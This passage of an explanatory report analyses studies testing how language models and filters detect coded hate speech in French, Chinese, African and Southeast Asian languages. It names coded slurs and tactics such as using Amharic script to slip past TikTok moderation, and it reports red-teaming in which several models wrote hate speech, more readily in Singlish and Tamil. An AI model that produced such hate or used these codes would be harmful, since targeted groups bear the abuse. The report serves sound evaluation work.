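Llama interpreted an Incels expression for mass murder targeting women as extreme emotional distress or rage, an error that would matter a great deal to a moderator. Extra posts can also be misleading. All ten example posts for "apache", which can refer to a transphobic meme, were about helicopters.

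The researchers also further trained a smaller multilingual model on the forum posts. This raised its F1 score by up to 5.2 points on judging how radical an English text was. The gains in French were smaller, as expected, since most of the posts were in English. Training on English extremist posts would probably help even less with a language less similar to English.

### "Swedes" in French and restaurant reviews in Chinese

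Users of some French forums sarcastically write "Suédois" (Swedes) for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent, partly to avoid automatic filters. *TOXIFRENCH* (Delaval, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini took a comment that something was "no more expensive than teachers and Swedes" as a price comparison, and suggested that the writer might mean the cost of living in Sweden. The model did recognize "Aldophite Laire" in another comment as a pun on Adolf Hitler, but that pun sounds like the name it stands for, while the sound of "Suédois" gives no clue to its coded meaning.

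This single example can't show how often models miss French codes. GPT-4o-mini scored 87% on the study's test of 1,388 comments, the best result of any existing model, but the researchers did not report a separate score for coded comments. The test may also overstate the model's accuracy. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label about 90% of their full dataset of 53,622 comments, and accepted its label when it classed a comment as harmless. If it missed a code, the test could have counted the wrong label as correct. Human annotators agreed with these labels in a sample, but Delaval and colleagues concede that a person who didn't know the "Suédois" code would probably make the same mistake.

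Chinese speakers on Google Maps use codes for a milder purpose, to warn one another about bad restaurants without the owner noticing. One code is "newspaper eat", a literal translation of *bao chi*, which is what *bu hao chi* ("not tasty") sounds like when spoken quickly. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 Chinese reviews, 900 of them with coded language, and gave five models a definition and examples before asking them to identify the coded reviews.

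| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

These are respectable scores for the larger models, but coded reviews were much more common in the test than they are in practice. When the researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews, they found only 19 coded ones, or 0.35%. If DeepSeek-V3.2 kept the same recall and false-alarm rate on 100,000 reviews, with coded reviews at that 0.35% rate, it would catch about 280 of the 350 coded reviews and wrongly flag about 3,100 others, so its precision would fall to roughly 8%. Its actual precision might be higher, because the test included harmless reviews that resembled coded ones.

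The reviews aren't hate speech, and most of their codes are respellings that a Chinese speaker can work out by reading them aloud. A model that does well on the reviews could still fail on an arbitrary code like "Suédois".

### Explaining an old code and spotting a new one

A model that correctly explains "cosmopolitan" has learned that code, perhaps from an article that exposed it. Mendelsohn and colleagues raise this possibility for GPT-3. Their glossary has been online since 2023, so newer models may have learned the answers from it.

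The explanation tests also leave out the hardest step, which is noticing that a word is coded. The researchers had already chosen the word and, in the most successful prompts, told the model that it had a secret meaning. Nobody could have given a moderator that hint when Ethiopians began using "junta" for any Tigrayan.

The IYKYK results are better evidence that a model can work out an unfamiliar meaning. The same model defined about twice as many Incels words correctly when given fuller instructions and ten posts, so it evidently used more than its memory of the word. But experts had selected those words, and the posts came from a forum where the words' in-group meanings were common. On an ordinary platform, ten posts with the word "junta" might all be news about military governments.

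To recognize a new code in a low-resource language, a model would have to rely on such examples and read the language well enough to learn from them. Someone would also have to notice the word and collect the posts. A model that searches the web could look up a code that journalists had exposed, but by then people would already have been using it for some time.

A stronger test would use codes that appeared after a model's training ended, mix them with ordinary uses of the same words, and require the model to find them unaided. None of these studies did all three. The newest models tested date from 2025. Models from late 2026 would very likely explain more of the glossary, but that could simply mean that their training data contained more about old codes.

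## Detectors and chatbots tested in Ethiopian and other African languages

In a test published in November 2025, GPT-4o correctly classified 88% of English posts as hateful or not hateful. In Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya it got about half right, which is no better than guessing because half of the test posts were hateful. Other tests in African languages have produced much better scores, sometimes with the same model. But detectors that did well on posts researchers had selected did far worse on random ones.

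### Five model families on Ethiopian posts

*Large Language Models as Detectors or Instigators of Hate Speech* (Ibrahim, Mulford and Batista-Navarro, 2025) draws on about 9.3 million YouTube and TikTok comments on videos by Ethiopian public figures. Civil society and media experts helped choose figures who were often attacked online. Annotators who knew the languages labelled about 17,000 of the comments and found hate in 3,934. For each hateful comment they recorded the target (such as an ethnic group), the type of abuse (such as a threat) and its nature (such as a slur, a stereotype or irony).

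The annotators often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.32 to 0.46 for pairs labelling Amharic. The researchers reused these scores from earlier work by the same people. The standard was strict, since two annotators counted as agreeing only if they chose the same target, type and nature. The researchers had compared the Oromo and Tigrinya annotators only on Amharic posts, so agreement on posts in those languages is unknown.

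The test used five sets of 1,000 posts, each half hateful: Oromo, Amharic, Tigrinya, English, and English mixed with an Ethiopian language. The paper lists only 422 hateful Tigrinya comments, so it is unclear where the other 78 came from. Each model received instructions in English, a definition of hate speech and six labelled examples from the set. Mistral 7B and the first DeepSeek and Qwen models of the sizes tested came out in 2023, and Llama 3 and GPT-4o came out in 2024.

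The table gives the F1 score, then accuracy. It leaves out DeepSeek 7B and a mid-sized Llama 3 model because some of their results must be wrong. The paper reports identical figures for both models in Tigrinya and English, and one model's Oromo figures are the same as the other's Amharic figures.

| Model | Oromo | Amharic | Tigrinya | Mixed English | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.15 / 51% | 0.30 / 50% | 0.38 / 47% | 0.24 / 54% | 0.88 / 88% |
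| Mistral 7B | 0.64 / 49% | 0.67 / 51% | 0.66 / 50% | 0.69 / 57% | 0.75 / 68% |
| Mistral 13B (compressed) | 0.20 / 48% | 0.13 / 53% | 0.07 / 50% | 0.44 / 55% | 0.89 / 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 / 45% | 0.59 / 49% | 0.61 / 49% | 0.62 / 59% | 0.82 / 78% |
| Llama 3 70B (compressed) | 0.11 / 47% | 0.06 / 50% | 0.00 / 50% | 0.11 / 51% | 0.89 / 89% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 0.26 / 49% | 0.37 / 50% | 0.44 / 47% | 0.46 / 51% | 0.65 / 66% |
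| Qwen 7B | 0.21 / 45% | 0.27 / 43% | 0.34 / 37% | 0.40 / 55% | 0.89 / 88% |
| Qwen 14B | 0.30 / 45% | 0.52 / 49% | 0.50 / 45% | 0.49 / 58% | 0.91 / 91% |
| Flagging every post | 0.67 / 50% | 0.67 / 50% | 0.67 / 50% | 0.67 / 50% | 0.67 / 50% |

Ibrahim and colleagues rank Mistral 7B first in all three Ethiopian languages because it had the highest F1 scores. But in Amharic it flagged about 986 of the 1,000 posts, and a program that flagged every post would have had the same F1 score of 0.67. GPT-4o flagged 107 hateful Amharic posts and 103 harmless ones, so it also performed at about chance level. The F1 scores in these three languages mostly reflect how often a model labels posts hateful, and accuracy is a better guide here because the two classes are the same size.

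The paper concludes that larger models often did worse in the Ethiopian languages. Llama 3's F1 score in Amharic fell from 0.59 with the small version to 0.06 with the large one because the large version flagged almost nothing, but accuracy stayed at about 50%. The researchers had also compressed the large version to fit their hardware, storing its parameters with fewer bits, but not the small one. The Qwen models allow a fairer comparison because none of them was compressed. From 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, their accuracy rose from 66% to 91% in English but did not improve in any Ethiopian language.

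The models performed much worse on English posts that mixed in other languages. GPT-4o's F1 score dropped from 0.88 on English posts to 0.24 on those that contained some Amharic, Oromo or Tigrinya. The paper suggests that people may mix languages to evade moderation, but many Ethiopians would write this way anyway.

### Requests to write hate speech

The researchers also asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 1.8B to write hate speech about people with particular identities. All five did, but only Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen complied immediately. Two reviewers judged that every model's output met the study's definition of hate speech, and that all but Qwen's matched the requested profile.

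The paper records only a yes or no for whether each model complied. It doesn't give the number of requests or the share that succeeded, so a model that complied once would look the same as one that always complied.

The requests were also all in English, and both reviewers were native English speakers. The test is therefore evidence that these models would write English abuse about Ethiopians, but it doesn't show whether they would write it in Amharic, or write it well. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that models fail to protect speakers of these languages while making it easy to harm them at scale. The second claim still needs testing in those languages, which they name as future work.

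### AfriHate's 15 languages

*AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of labelled posts. It contains tweets from 2012 to 2023 in Algerian and Moroccan Arabic, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Oromo, Somali, Swahili, Tigrinya, Twi, isiXhosa, Yorùbá and isiZulu.

The team needed local help to find the tweets. Of the languages studied, Twitter's search tool could filter only for Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team searched mostly by keyword, location and account. Native speakers supplied hateful, abusive or controversial words, and social media influencers asked their followers to send in more through an anonymous form. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected all the tweets by hand.

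Keywords still brought in many harmless posts. "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, and words like it filled the first Hausa sample with neutral tweets. Annotators for Hausa and several other languages therefore began by picking out tweets that looked hateful or abusive.

Trained native speakers, usually three or four per tweet, then labelled the tweets as hateful, abusive or neutral, and the majority decided the label. Agreement between them, measured with a different version of kappa, ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and isiZulu. Muhammad and colleagues think some of the scores were high partly because the selection had already removed many doubtful cases.

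Annotators also marked whom each hateful tweet targeted. In Tigrinya, 2,251 of the 2,940 hateful tweets attacked people over politics and 573 over ethnicity. A platform that protects ethnic groups but not political parties would have to tell these two kinds of attack apart, which would be hard with a word like "junta". In the Tigray war, the word could mean a party's forces or any Tigrayan.

The team compared three approaches. Fine-tuning trains a small existing model further on the labelled tweets. SetFit also trains a small model, but on only a few examples. Prompting gives a large model instructions and up to 20 examples, without further training. AfroXLMR-76L, a small model for African languages, reached an average F1 score of 0.78 after fine-tuning on all 15 languages together. GPT-4o scored about 0.62 with no examples and 0.71 with 20. The best open model, Gemma 2 27B, released in 2024,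 reached about 0.57 with 20 examples. SetFit reached about 0.53 at best.

The averages hide large differences in how well the models recognized hateful tweets, as opposed to merely abusive ones.

| Language | Hateful tweets in the dataset | F1 for hate, fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L | F1 for hate, GPT-4o with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 3,974 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
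| Oromo | 2,293 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Kinyarwanda | 1,268 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Somali | 388 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Hausa | 343 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Yorùbá | 150 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| isiZulu | 147 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Fine-tuned models usually performed best where they had thousands of hateful tweets to learn from. With only 150 in Yorùbá, fine-tuning almost completely failed, and GPT-4o did much better. The isiZulu result doesn't fit this pattern, so the number of examples can't fully explain the results.

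These results also make the near-chance scores from the Ethiopian study look too pessimistic. GPT-4o's F1 scores, averaged over AfriHate's three labels, were 0.66 in Amharic, 0.65 in Oromo and 0.56 in Tigrinya, where guessing would give roughly 0.33. *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025) reports a score of 0.71 for GPT-4o on abusive Tigrinya comments, though a small fine-tuned Tigrinya model scored 15 points higher.

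Part of the gap may come from the posts. AfriHate's keywords favour tweets with openly abusive words, which are easier to spot. Ibrahim and colleagues' definition also requires a model to ignore insults that don't attack a protected group. But a fault in the data or the scoring is also possible, because nearly every model scores near 50% in three languages and some rows of the results are plainly wrong. GPT-4o could probably read more Amharic than its score on that test suggests.

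### Selected posts and random posts

In nearly all these tests, researchers choose posts that are likely to be hateful, because a random sample would contain almost none. This makes detection much easier than it would be on a platform.

In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) studied hate speech on Nigerian Twitter. Four annotators, one each from the Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Fulani ethnic groups, labelled almost 36,000 tweets, with three labels per tweet. Some of the tweets came from keyword searches or were ones a model predicted were hateful. The other 30,000 were a random sample, of which only 49 (0.16%) were hateful.

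The researchers scored detectors by average precision, which summarizes precision over all possible cutoffs and reaches 100% if every hateful tweet ranks above every non-hateful tweet. They built one of the detectors, NaijaXLM-T, by training a multilingual model on 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets and then on their labelled examples.

| Detector | Tweets that detectors had scored as likely hate | Random tweets |
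|---|---|---|
| NaijaXLM-T (2024) | 89% | 34% |
| Perspective | 60% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5, without examples | 60% | 3% |

Much of the drop occurs because hate is rare, as with the coded restaurant reviews on Google Maps. A detector that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 94% when half the posts are hateful, but only 2.5% when 0.16% are.

Hateful tweets in the random sample also rarely contained the team's keywords. About 94% contained none, compared with only 7.5% of hateful tweets in the sample built from those keywords. The random sample had only 49 hateful tweets, so the exact share is uncertain, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. A dataset built from a word list will mostly train and test detectors on the words in that list. This matters for AfriHate too, and above all for coded language, which people choose because it isn't on any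 list.

Most of the Nigerian tweets (77%) were in English, so this is mainly evidence about local usage rather than low-resource languages. A detector the team had trained on American posts gave high hate scores to tweets containing an ordinary Hausa greeting, because a word in the greeting looks like an antisemitic slur in English. Facebook's mistake with "kalar" and chairs was similar, but it involved only one language.

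A detector with poor precision can still help people decide what to read first. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that moderators who reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, about 9,200 a day, would see 60% of the hateful ones. To see 76%, they would have to review ten times as many.

A later audit tested detectors on random tweets from a single day in September 2022. An early paper on that data, *HateDay* (2024), found that standard academic datasets greatly overstate how well detectors work, most of all in non-European languages. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports the full audit, in which the best detector's average precision was 10% for tweets from Kenya and 5% for Nigeria. It was also only 7% for the United States, so a shortage of training text can't be the main reason for the low scores. A World Bank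 model for Nigerian tweets, apparently the one from NaijaHate, did no better than 5%. Its earlier score of 34% may have been optimistic, though each random sample held only about 50 hateful tweets.

Five months later, only 6 of the 59 hateful tweets from Kenya, 4 of the 51 from Nigeria and 8 of the 52 from the United States were gone. These counts include any tweets that users deleted themselves.

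### Amharic script as a cover on TikTok

Weak moderation of Amharic may also let people get away with hate in other languages. Researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, were collecting hate speech in Europe when they came across TikTok comments containing Amharic text. ISD's *Hidden hate* (2025) describes 134 such comments from May to August 2024, on videos about subjects such as Holocaust denial and far-right terrorism.

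In 116 of the 134 comments, users put Amharic text next to a message in a European language. In the other 18, they translated the message itself into Amharic, and 17 of those contained clear incitement to violence. Anyone who reads Amharic would immediately understand the translated comments, which ISD calls "coded", so TikTok needed only knowledge of Amharic to catch them.

The researchers reported 16 of the worst comments through the form that EU law requires for illegal content. TikTok answered 11 of the reports and agreed to remove or limit 5 comments. It declined to remove the other 6, 5 of which explicitly called for genocide against a protected group. Four of the 6 were in English, one was in Polish and one was in Czech, all languages that TikTok should find easier to moderate than Amharic.

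Sixteen reports are far too few to estimate how often TikTok fails. ISD also didn't report similar comments without the Amharic text, so it can't tell whether the script was the cause or TikTok handles such reports badly in general. The 134 comments can't show how well the trick works either, because ISD couldn't have found any that TikTok had already removed. ISD describes the research as exploratory and says only a small number of users do this. The research still gives reason to worry that neglecting one language can weaken moderation in others.

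### Language knowledge, code knowledge and newer models

Researchers could find out why a detector fails by testing it on open and coded hate speech in the same language. If it misses both, it probably can't process the language well enough. If it catches the open hate speech but misses the coded hate speech, it lacks knowledge of the code or the situation. None of the main African datasets includes this comparison.

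| Dataset | What annotators marked | Score for coded hate | Newest general language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Target, type and nature of abuse, including irony and stereotypes | None, models only answered "hate" or "no hate" | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| AfriHate | Hateful, abusive or neutral, and the target | None | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) |
| NaijaHate | Hateful, offensive or neutral, and the target | None | GPT-3.5 (2022) |
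| Audit of 2026 | Hateful or not, violent or not, and the target | None | GPT-5.1 (November 2025), on eight major languages only |

Ibrahim and colleagues come closest, because their annotators labeled irony and stereotypes. Even a breakdown by those labels would cover only part of the problem, since a post can call Tigrayans "junta" without being ironic.

*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that models understand African languages less well than English. It compiles results on seven general tasks, such as answering questions about a text, in 14 African languages. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, averaged 81% in English and 67% in the African languages. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, averaged 70% and 40%. Poor knowledge of the language therefore explains much of the failure of small models. It explains less of the failure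 of larger ones, which can follow much of what they read but may still not know what a word has come to mean.

Context can make up for some of this. In the Tigrinya test, GPT-4o and other leading models did better when researchers added the title and a description of the video being commented on, which supplied a little of the situational knowledge a human moderator would have.

No published test seems to have measured how well a 2026 model detects hate speech in an African language. GPT-5.1 is the newest model in these detection tests. On random tweets in languages such as Arabic, Turkish and Indonesian, it caught most of the hateful posts only by also flagging a great many harmless ones. Other recent work tests chatbots and their safeguards. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) presents dialogues in 10 African languages, built to test whether guard models can apply a written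 safety policy.

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how models, including the 2026 models Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, respond to harmful requests in seven African languages. It counted off-target answers separately from refusals, because a model that misunderstands a request hasn't refused it. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave off-target answers to 22% of the English requests and 44% of those in African languages. It can hardly have misunderstood a fifth of the English requests, so some of these answers must be evasions. But the doubling suggests that even a leading 2026 model sometimes failed to understand requests in African languages.

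## Tests built by local speakers in Southeast Asia

In March 2026, researchers in Singapore published a set of hate speech tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. The best model they tested recognized nearly all open attacks, but it also flagged most sentences that quoted an insult in order to condemn it. The researchers found this error by using functional tests, which are short, controlled examples that each check one ability of a classifier. The African datasets consist of real posts with broad labels, so they can't isolate errors this way.

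### How a functional test works

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) took the method from software engineering and applied it to English hate speech. They asked 21 employees of British, German and American organizations that deal with online hate what moderation systems get wrong. Several complained that the systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it.

HateCheck has 3,728 sentences in 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones as closely as possible. Some of these harmless sentences negate or quote a hateful statement, and others contain a reclaimed slur, which members of the insulted group use for themselves.

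Here is an invented pair, with X in place of a slur:

- "My new neighbours are X." (hateful)
- "Stop calling my new neighbours X." (harmless)

Both sentences contain the slur and mention the same people, so a classifier that only looks for the word will get one of them wrong. A hypothetical test of 100 sentences can compare two filters.

| Sentences (invented figures) | Filter A: flags every X | Filter B: errors spread evenly |
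|---|---|---|
| 40 attacks with X | 40 correct | 32 correct |
| 40 harmless sentences without X | 40 correct | 32 correct |
| 20 sentences that condemn the use of X | 0 correct | 16 correct |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Anyone who saw only the last row would think the filters equally good, but Filter A would delete every complaint about the slur.

Real filters have made the same mistake. In December 2020, Google's Perspective got 76.6% of the HateCheck sentences right. It caught every direct threat, but it correctly classified only 15.6% of sentences that quoted hate to denounce it and 3.8% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die", which negate a hateful statement.

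### SEAHateCheck

*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) built its Southeast Asian tests from about 655 English templates with gaps for a group's name or a slur. Language models drafted translations, and two native speakers of each language corrected or replaced them. Local experts used national laws to decide which groups to include, so the Philippine and Vietnamese tests cover people with HIV and the Thai tests cover vulnerable workers. Experts also supplied 10 to 15 common slurs for each language.

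Filling the gaps produced 31,172 sentences by the paper's main count, though its breakdown by language adds up to 35,748. Three native speakers checked each of 16,415 sentences. The researchers kept the 13,579 that all three gave the intended label and none marked as unnatural or unclear.

The checkers found problems that a translator working only from the English could easily have missed. Some of the Thai slurs were too mild to make a sentence hateful. A Vietnamese template about preferring death to dating a member of a group made no sense when the group was children. Some insults had no Indonesian equivalent.

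The researchers tested 12 models released between June 2024 and January 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini did best in all four languages, with F1 scores from 0.80 in Thai to 0.89 in Indonesian. The table compares o3-mini with a DeepSeek chat model on five of the tests.

| Share classified correctly | o3-mini: Tagalog / Thai / Vietnamese | DeepSeek: Tagalog / Thai / Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Open dehumanization (hateful) | 98% / 91% / 98% | 79% / 72% / 88% |
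| Implied contempt (hateful) | 88% / 85% / 91% | 38% / 43% / 57% |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 87% / 99% / 100% | 99% / 99% / 100% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it (harmless) | 14% / 32% / 15% | 55% / 52% / 28% |
| Hate mentioned to condemn it (harmless) | 29% / 57% / 45% | 86% / 71% / 61% |

These two models handled negation well, unlike Perspective in 2020, but had much more difficulty with quotation. A platform that relied on o3-mini would probably delete many posts by people objecting to hate, as Facebook did in 2017 with posts that criticized the word "kalar". DeepSeek flagged fewer of these sentences but missed most of the implied contempt in Tagalog and Thai. The instructions may partly explain the errors on quotation, since they defined hate speech and asked for a one-word label but didn't mention quotation. Adding a sentence about it might have helped, but the researchers didn't try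 this.

The results for implied contempt look encouraging, but a model could do well on this test without knowing coded terms like "junta" or "west gate". A typical English template reads "If I woke up as" a member of some group, "I would kill myself". The writer names the group, so the model only has to recognize the contempt.

There is less evidence about local slang. The paper's abstract calls slang the hardest category, but no test isolates it, and quoted hate has the lowest scores in the detailed results. The closest test uses hateful sentences that contain slurs. In Thai, o3-mini caught 82% of them and DeepSeek caught 15%. The Tagalog and Vietnamese versions each had at most 28 checked sentences, too few for a reliable percentage.

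Ng and colleagues also had a language model write 19,802 sentences in a more casual style. On these, o3-mini's F1 score fell from 0.83 to 0.75 in Tagalog and from 0.89 to 0.82 in Indonesian. Slang may explain some of the drop, but so may faulty test sentences, since native speakers approved only 72% of a sample of 400.

### What chatbots write in Singapore's languages

Singlish is an English-based creole that draws on Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025) built SGToxicGuard from sentences in HateCheck and its Singaporean version, SGHateCheck, to test what chatbots write in Singlish, Chinese, Malay, Tamil and English. They tried it on six models from 2024.

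The chatbots seldom replied to a hateful remark with hate. GPT-4o mini did so less than 0.4% of the time in every language, and the worst rate was about 15%, for SeaLLM in Tamil. The chatbots did much worse when asked to write tweets that conveyed a hateful statement.

| Share of tweets judged hateful | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 32% | 15% | 16% | 45% |
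| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1% | 36% | 5% | 9% | 36% |
| SEA-LION v2 | 10% | 18% | 23% | 28% | 34% |
| SeaLLM v3 7B | 9% | 60% | 43% | 39% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 57% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 54% | 75% | 70% | 57% |

A shortage of training text can't fully explain these figures. Llama 3.1 had its worst result in Chinese, which has plenty of training text. GPT-4o mini presumably understands most Singlish, yet it wrote hateful tweets about 20 times as often in Singlish as in standard English. Developers had tuned SeaLLM and SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages, but both still did worse in them than in English. The models' training to refuse seems to have depended heavily on standard English wording.

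In another task, the chatbots had to complete a hateful sentence by choosing one of 15 groups or a neutral answer. GPT-4o mini picked a group for 3% of the English sentences and 73% of the Tamil ones. It did so for only 8% of the Malay ones, so it didn't do badly in every language with less data.

GPT-4o mini also classified the replies and tweets, including its own, as hateful or not, and it may be less accurate in Tamil than in English. The researchers report that its labels largely matched human ones in a sample. The sets of hateful statements also differed in size between languages, so the statements may account for some of the gap. Neither problem seems likely to explain a rise from 2% to 45%.

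### RabakBench and LionGuard

RabakBench, named after a Singaporean word for "extreme", tests filters instead of chatbots. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) began with Singlish comments from local web forums, some of which mixed languages, and reworded some as requests to a chatbot. They also had language models write sentences meant to fool existing filters, and a person removed any that made no sense or didn't fit local usage. This gave them 1,341 Singlish examples of hate, insults, sexual content, self-harm and other categories, along with harmless text.

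Three language models labelled the examples by majority vote. The researchers had chosen these models by comparing six candidates with six Singlish-speaking experts on only 50 examples. If all three models missed a coded term, the answer key would be wrong. The French test had the same weakness with "Suédois".

Chua and colleagues ran 13 filters on the full benchmark and found that performance degraded significantly. One of the filters was LionGuard, which was built for Singlish. The Singlish posts in *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025), a study of how to translate abuse without toning it down, came from LionGuard's data.

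RabakBench isn't an entirely fair way to compare LionGuard with commercial filters. The researchers searched for difficult sentences using LionGuard, Meta's Llama Guard 3, and services from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. About 22% of the Singlish examples came from this search. Some sentences were therefore chosen because at least one of these five filters had failed on them, which puts the five at a disadvantage against the other eight filters tested.

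### Training a small local filter

The SEAHateCheck study gives a clearer comparison between small filters and large commercial models. The researchers fine-tuned nine open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on labelled posts, up to 5,000 from each dataset. Each training example contained a definition of hate speech, a post and the correct label. They used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. This takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model.

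The table shows F1 scores for Google's Gemma 2 9B, the best of the nine in most languages after training.

| Language | Gemma before | Gemma after | o3-mini, no extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singlish | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Vietnamese | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Thai | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Tagalog | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Indonesian | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Tamil | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Malay | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
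| Mandarin | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.83 |

A small model that an organization can run on its own computers can therefore match or slightly beat a commercial one in some languages, but its training data has to suit the task. The Mandarin tests include words that people disguise by splitting characters or spelling them in Latin letters, and the researchers suspect that the training posts had too few examples of such words.

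Gemma gained 12 points on Singlish after training on posts from two general English hate speech datasets, with no Singlish dataset. It may have learned more about labelling hate speech in general than about Singapore. A filter meant to catch local codes would still need examples of them.

### Translated and local test data

A guard model's list of supported languages doesn't show how well it recognizes local coded language in any of them. PolyGuard, a family of multilingual guard models, has a benchmark in 17 languages. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) found that only one is Southeast Asian. They class the benchmark among those built mostly by translating English data, with people checking only some of the translations, and they found no culturally specific content in it.

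A translated test keeps the topics of the original. It can check whether a filter recognizes a Burmese sentence that calls people vermin, but it will never contain "west gate", because no English author would have written that about the Rohingya. Translation can also destroy a code, as when the Russian "taziki" becomes "washbowls" in English. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) warn in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* that translating posts into English can lose their social and cultural context.

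Even tests by local speakers often contain a good deal of translation.

| Test | Source of the wording |
|---|---|
| PolyGuard's benchmark | English data, mostly translated, with some human checking |
| SEAHateCheck | English templates that native speakers edited, with local groups and slurs |
| RabakBench in Singlish | Local forum posts and sentences from language models |
| RabakBench in Chinese, Malay and Tamil | The Singlish examples, translated by a language model |
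| SEA-SafeguardBench, general part | English data that native speakers edited after machine translation |
| SEA-SafeguardBench, "in the wild" part | Prompts that native speakers wrote about local topics |

RabakBench's Tamil examples can test whether a filter can handle Singaporean topics in Tamil, but they can't include coded language that only Tamil speakers use.

SEA-SafeguardBench can be used to compare the two approaches, although it covers many kinds of harm besides hate. Its prompts are in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, each with an English version. Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models, using a score out of 100 similar to average precision. On average, the models scored 5 to 6 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, and they did worst in Burmese and Tamil. On the general prompts, Meta's Llama Guard 4 dropped from 92.6 in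 English to 84.6 in the Southeast Asian languages. The older Llama Guard 3 8B dropped less, from 93.9 to 90.4.

The prompts that native speakers wrote were, surprisingly, no harder than the translated general prompts. In the local languages, GPT-4o scored 98.1 on the native speakers' prompts and 92.3 on the translated ones. People asked to write an unsafe prompt may well write an obvious one, so having local speakers write the prompts helps test for coded language only if they are asked to include it.

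A third set consists of requests for harmful or misleading content about things people in each country shouldn't do. GPT-4o scored only 65.2 on it in English and 59.7 in the local languages. The low English score suggests the model lacked knowledge of local norms as well as languages. But annotators often disagreed about whether these prompts were safe, for example when the prompts involved criticism of the Thai royal family. The researchers counted disputed prompts as safe, which left fewer harmful ones to find and tends to lower this kind of score.

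### What template tests leave out

Researchers have tended to drop the tests most relevant to coded language. The English HateCheck includes tests for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words spelled like slurs. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, omits both because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. Native-speaking experts wrote its 36,582 cases by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). SEAHateCheck leaves out the same two tests.

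This decision is understandable because English homonyms rarely remain homonyms when translated. But other languages can have their own, and native speakers could write tests for them, such as Burmese sentences about "kalar" and chairs.

The requirement that all annotators agree also makes coded language harder to include. It gives each sentence a clear answer, but it removes sentences that only some native speakers find hateful, and a dog whistle is meant to divide readers this way. The people who translated and checked SEAHateCheck were mostly students of about 20 from large cities, who may know the latest online slang but not the words that older or rural speakers use.

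SEAHateCheck's sentences are artificial too. Its templates have at most two sentences and no surrounding conversation, and Ng and colleagues point out that messages that look harmless separately can be toxic together. They left mixed-language sentences for later work, although people in the region often mix languages online. Templates also cannot supply the situational knowledge needed to judge posts like those about Meareg Amare in Ethiopia.

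Slurs and targets also change. A fixed list of 10 to 15 slurs gradually goes out of date, so Röttger and colleagues suggested continually adding new examples. Ng and colleagues concede that the laws they used to choose groups lag behind changes in which groups are vulnerable. The law would be an even worse guide in a country whose government was persecuting a minority.

Röttger and colleagues also caution that a good result shows only that a model lacks one specific weakness. Failures are more informative. When o3-mini flags as hateful 86% of Tagalog sentences that quote hate to condemn it, a developer knows what to fix and can use the same sentences to test the fix.

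## Harmful requests translated into low-resource languages

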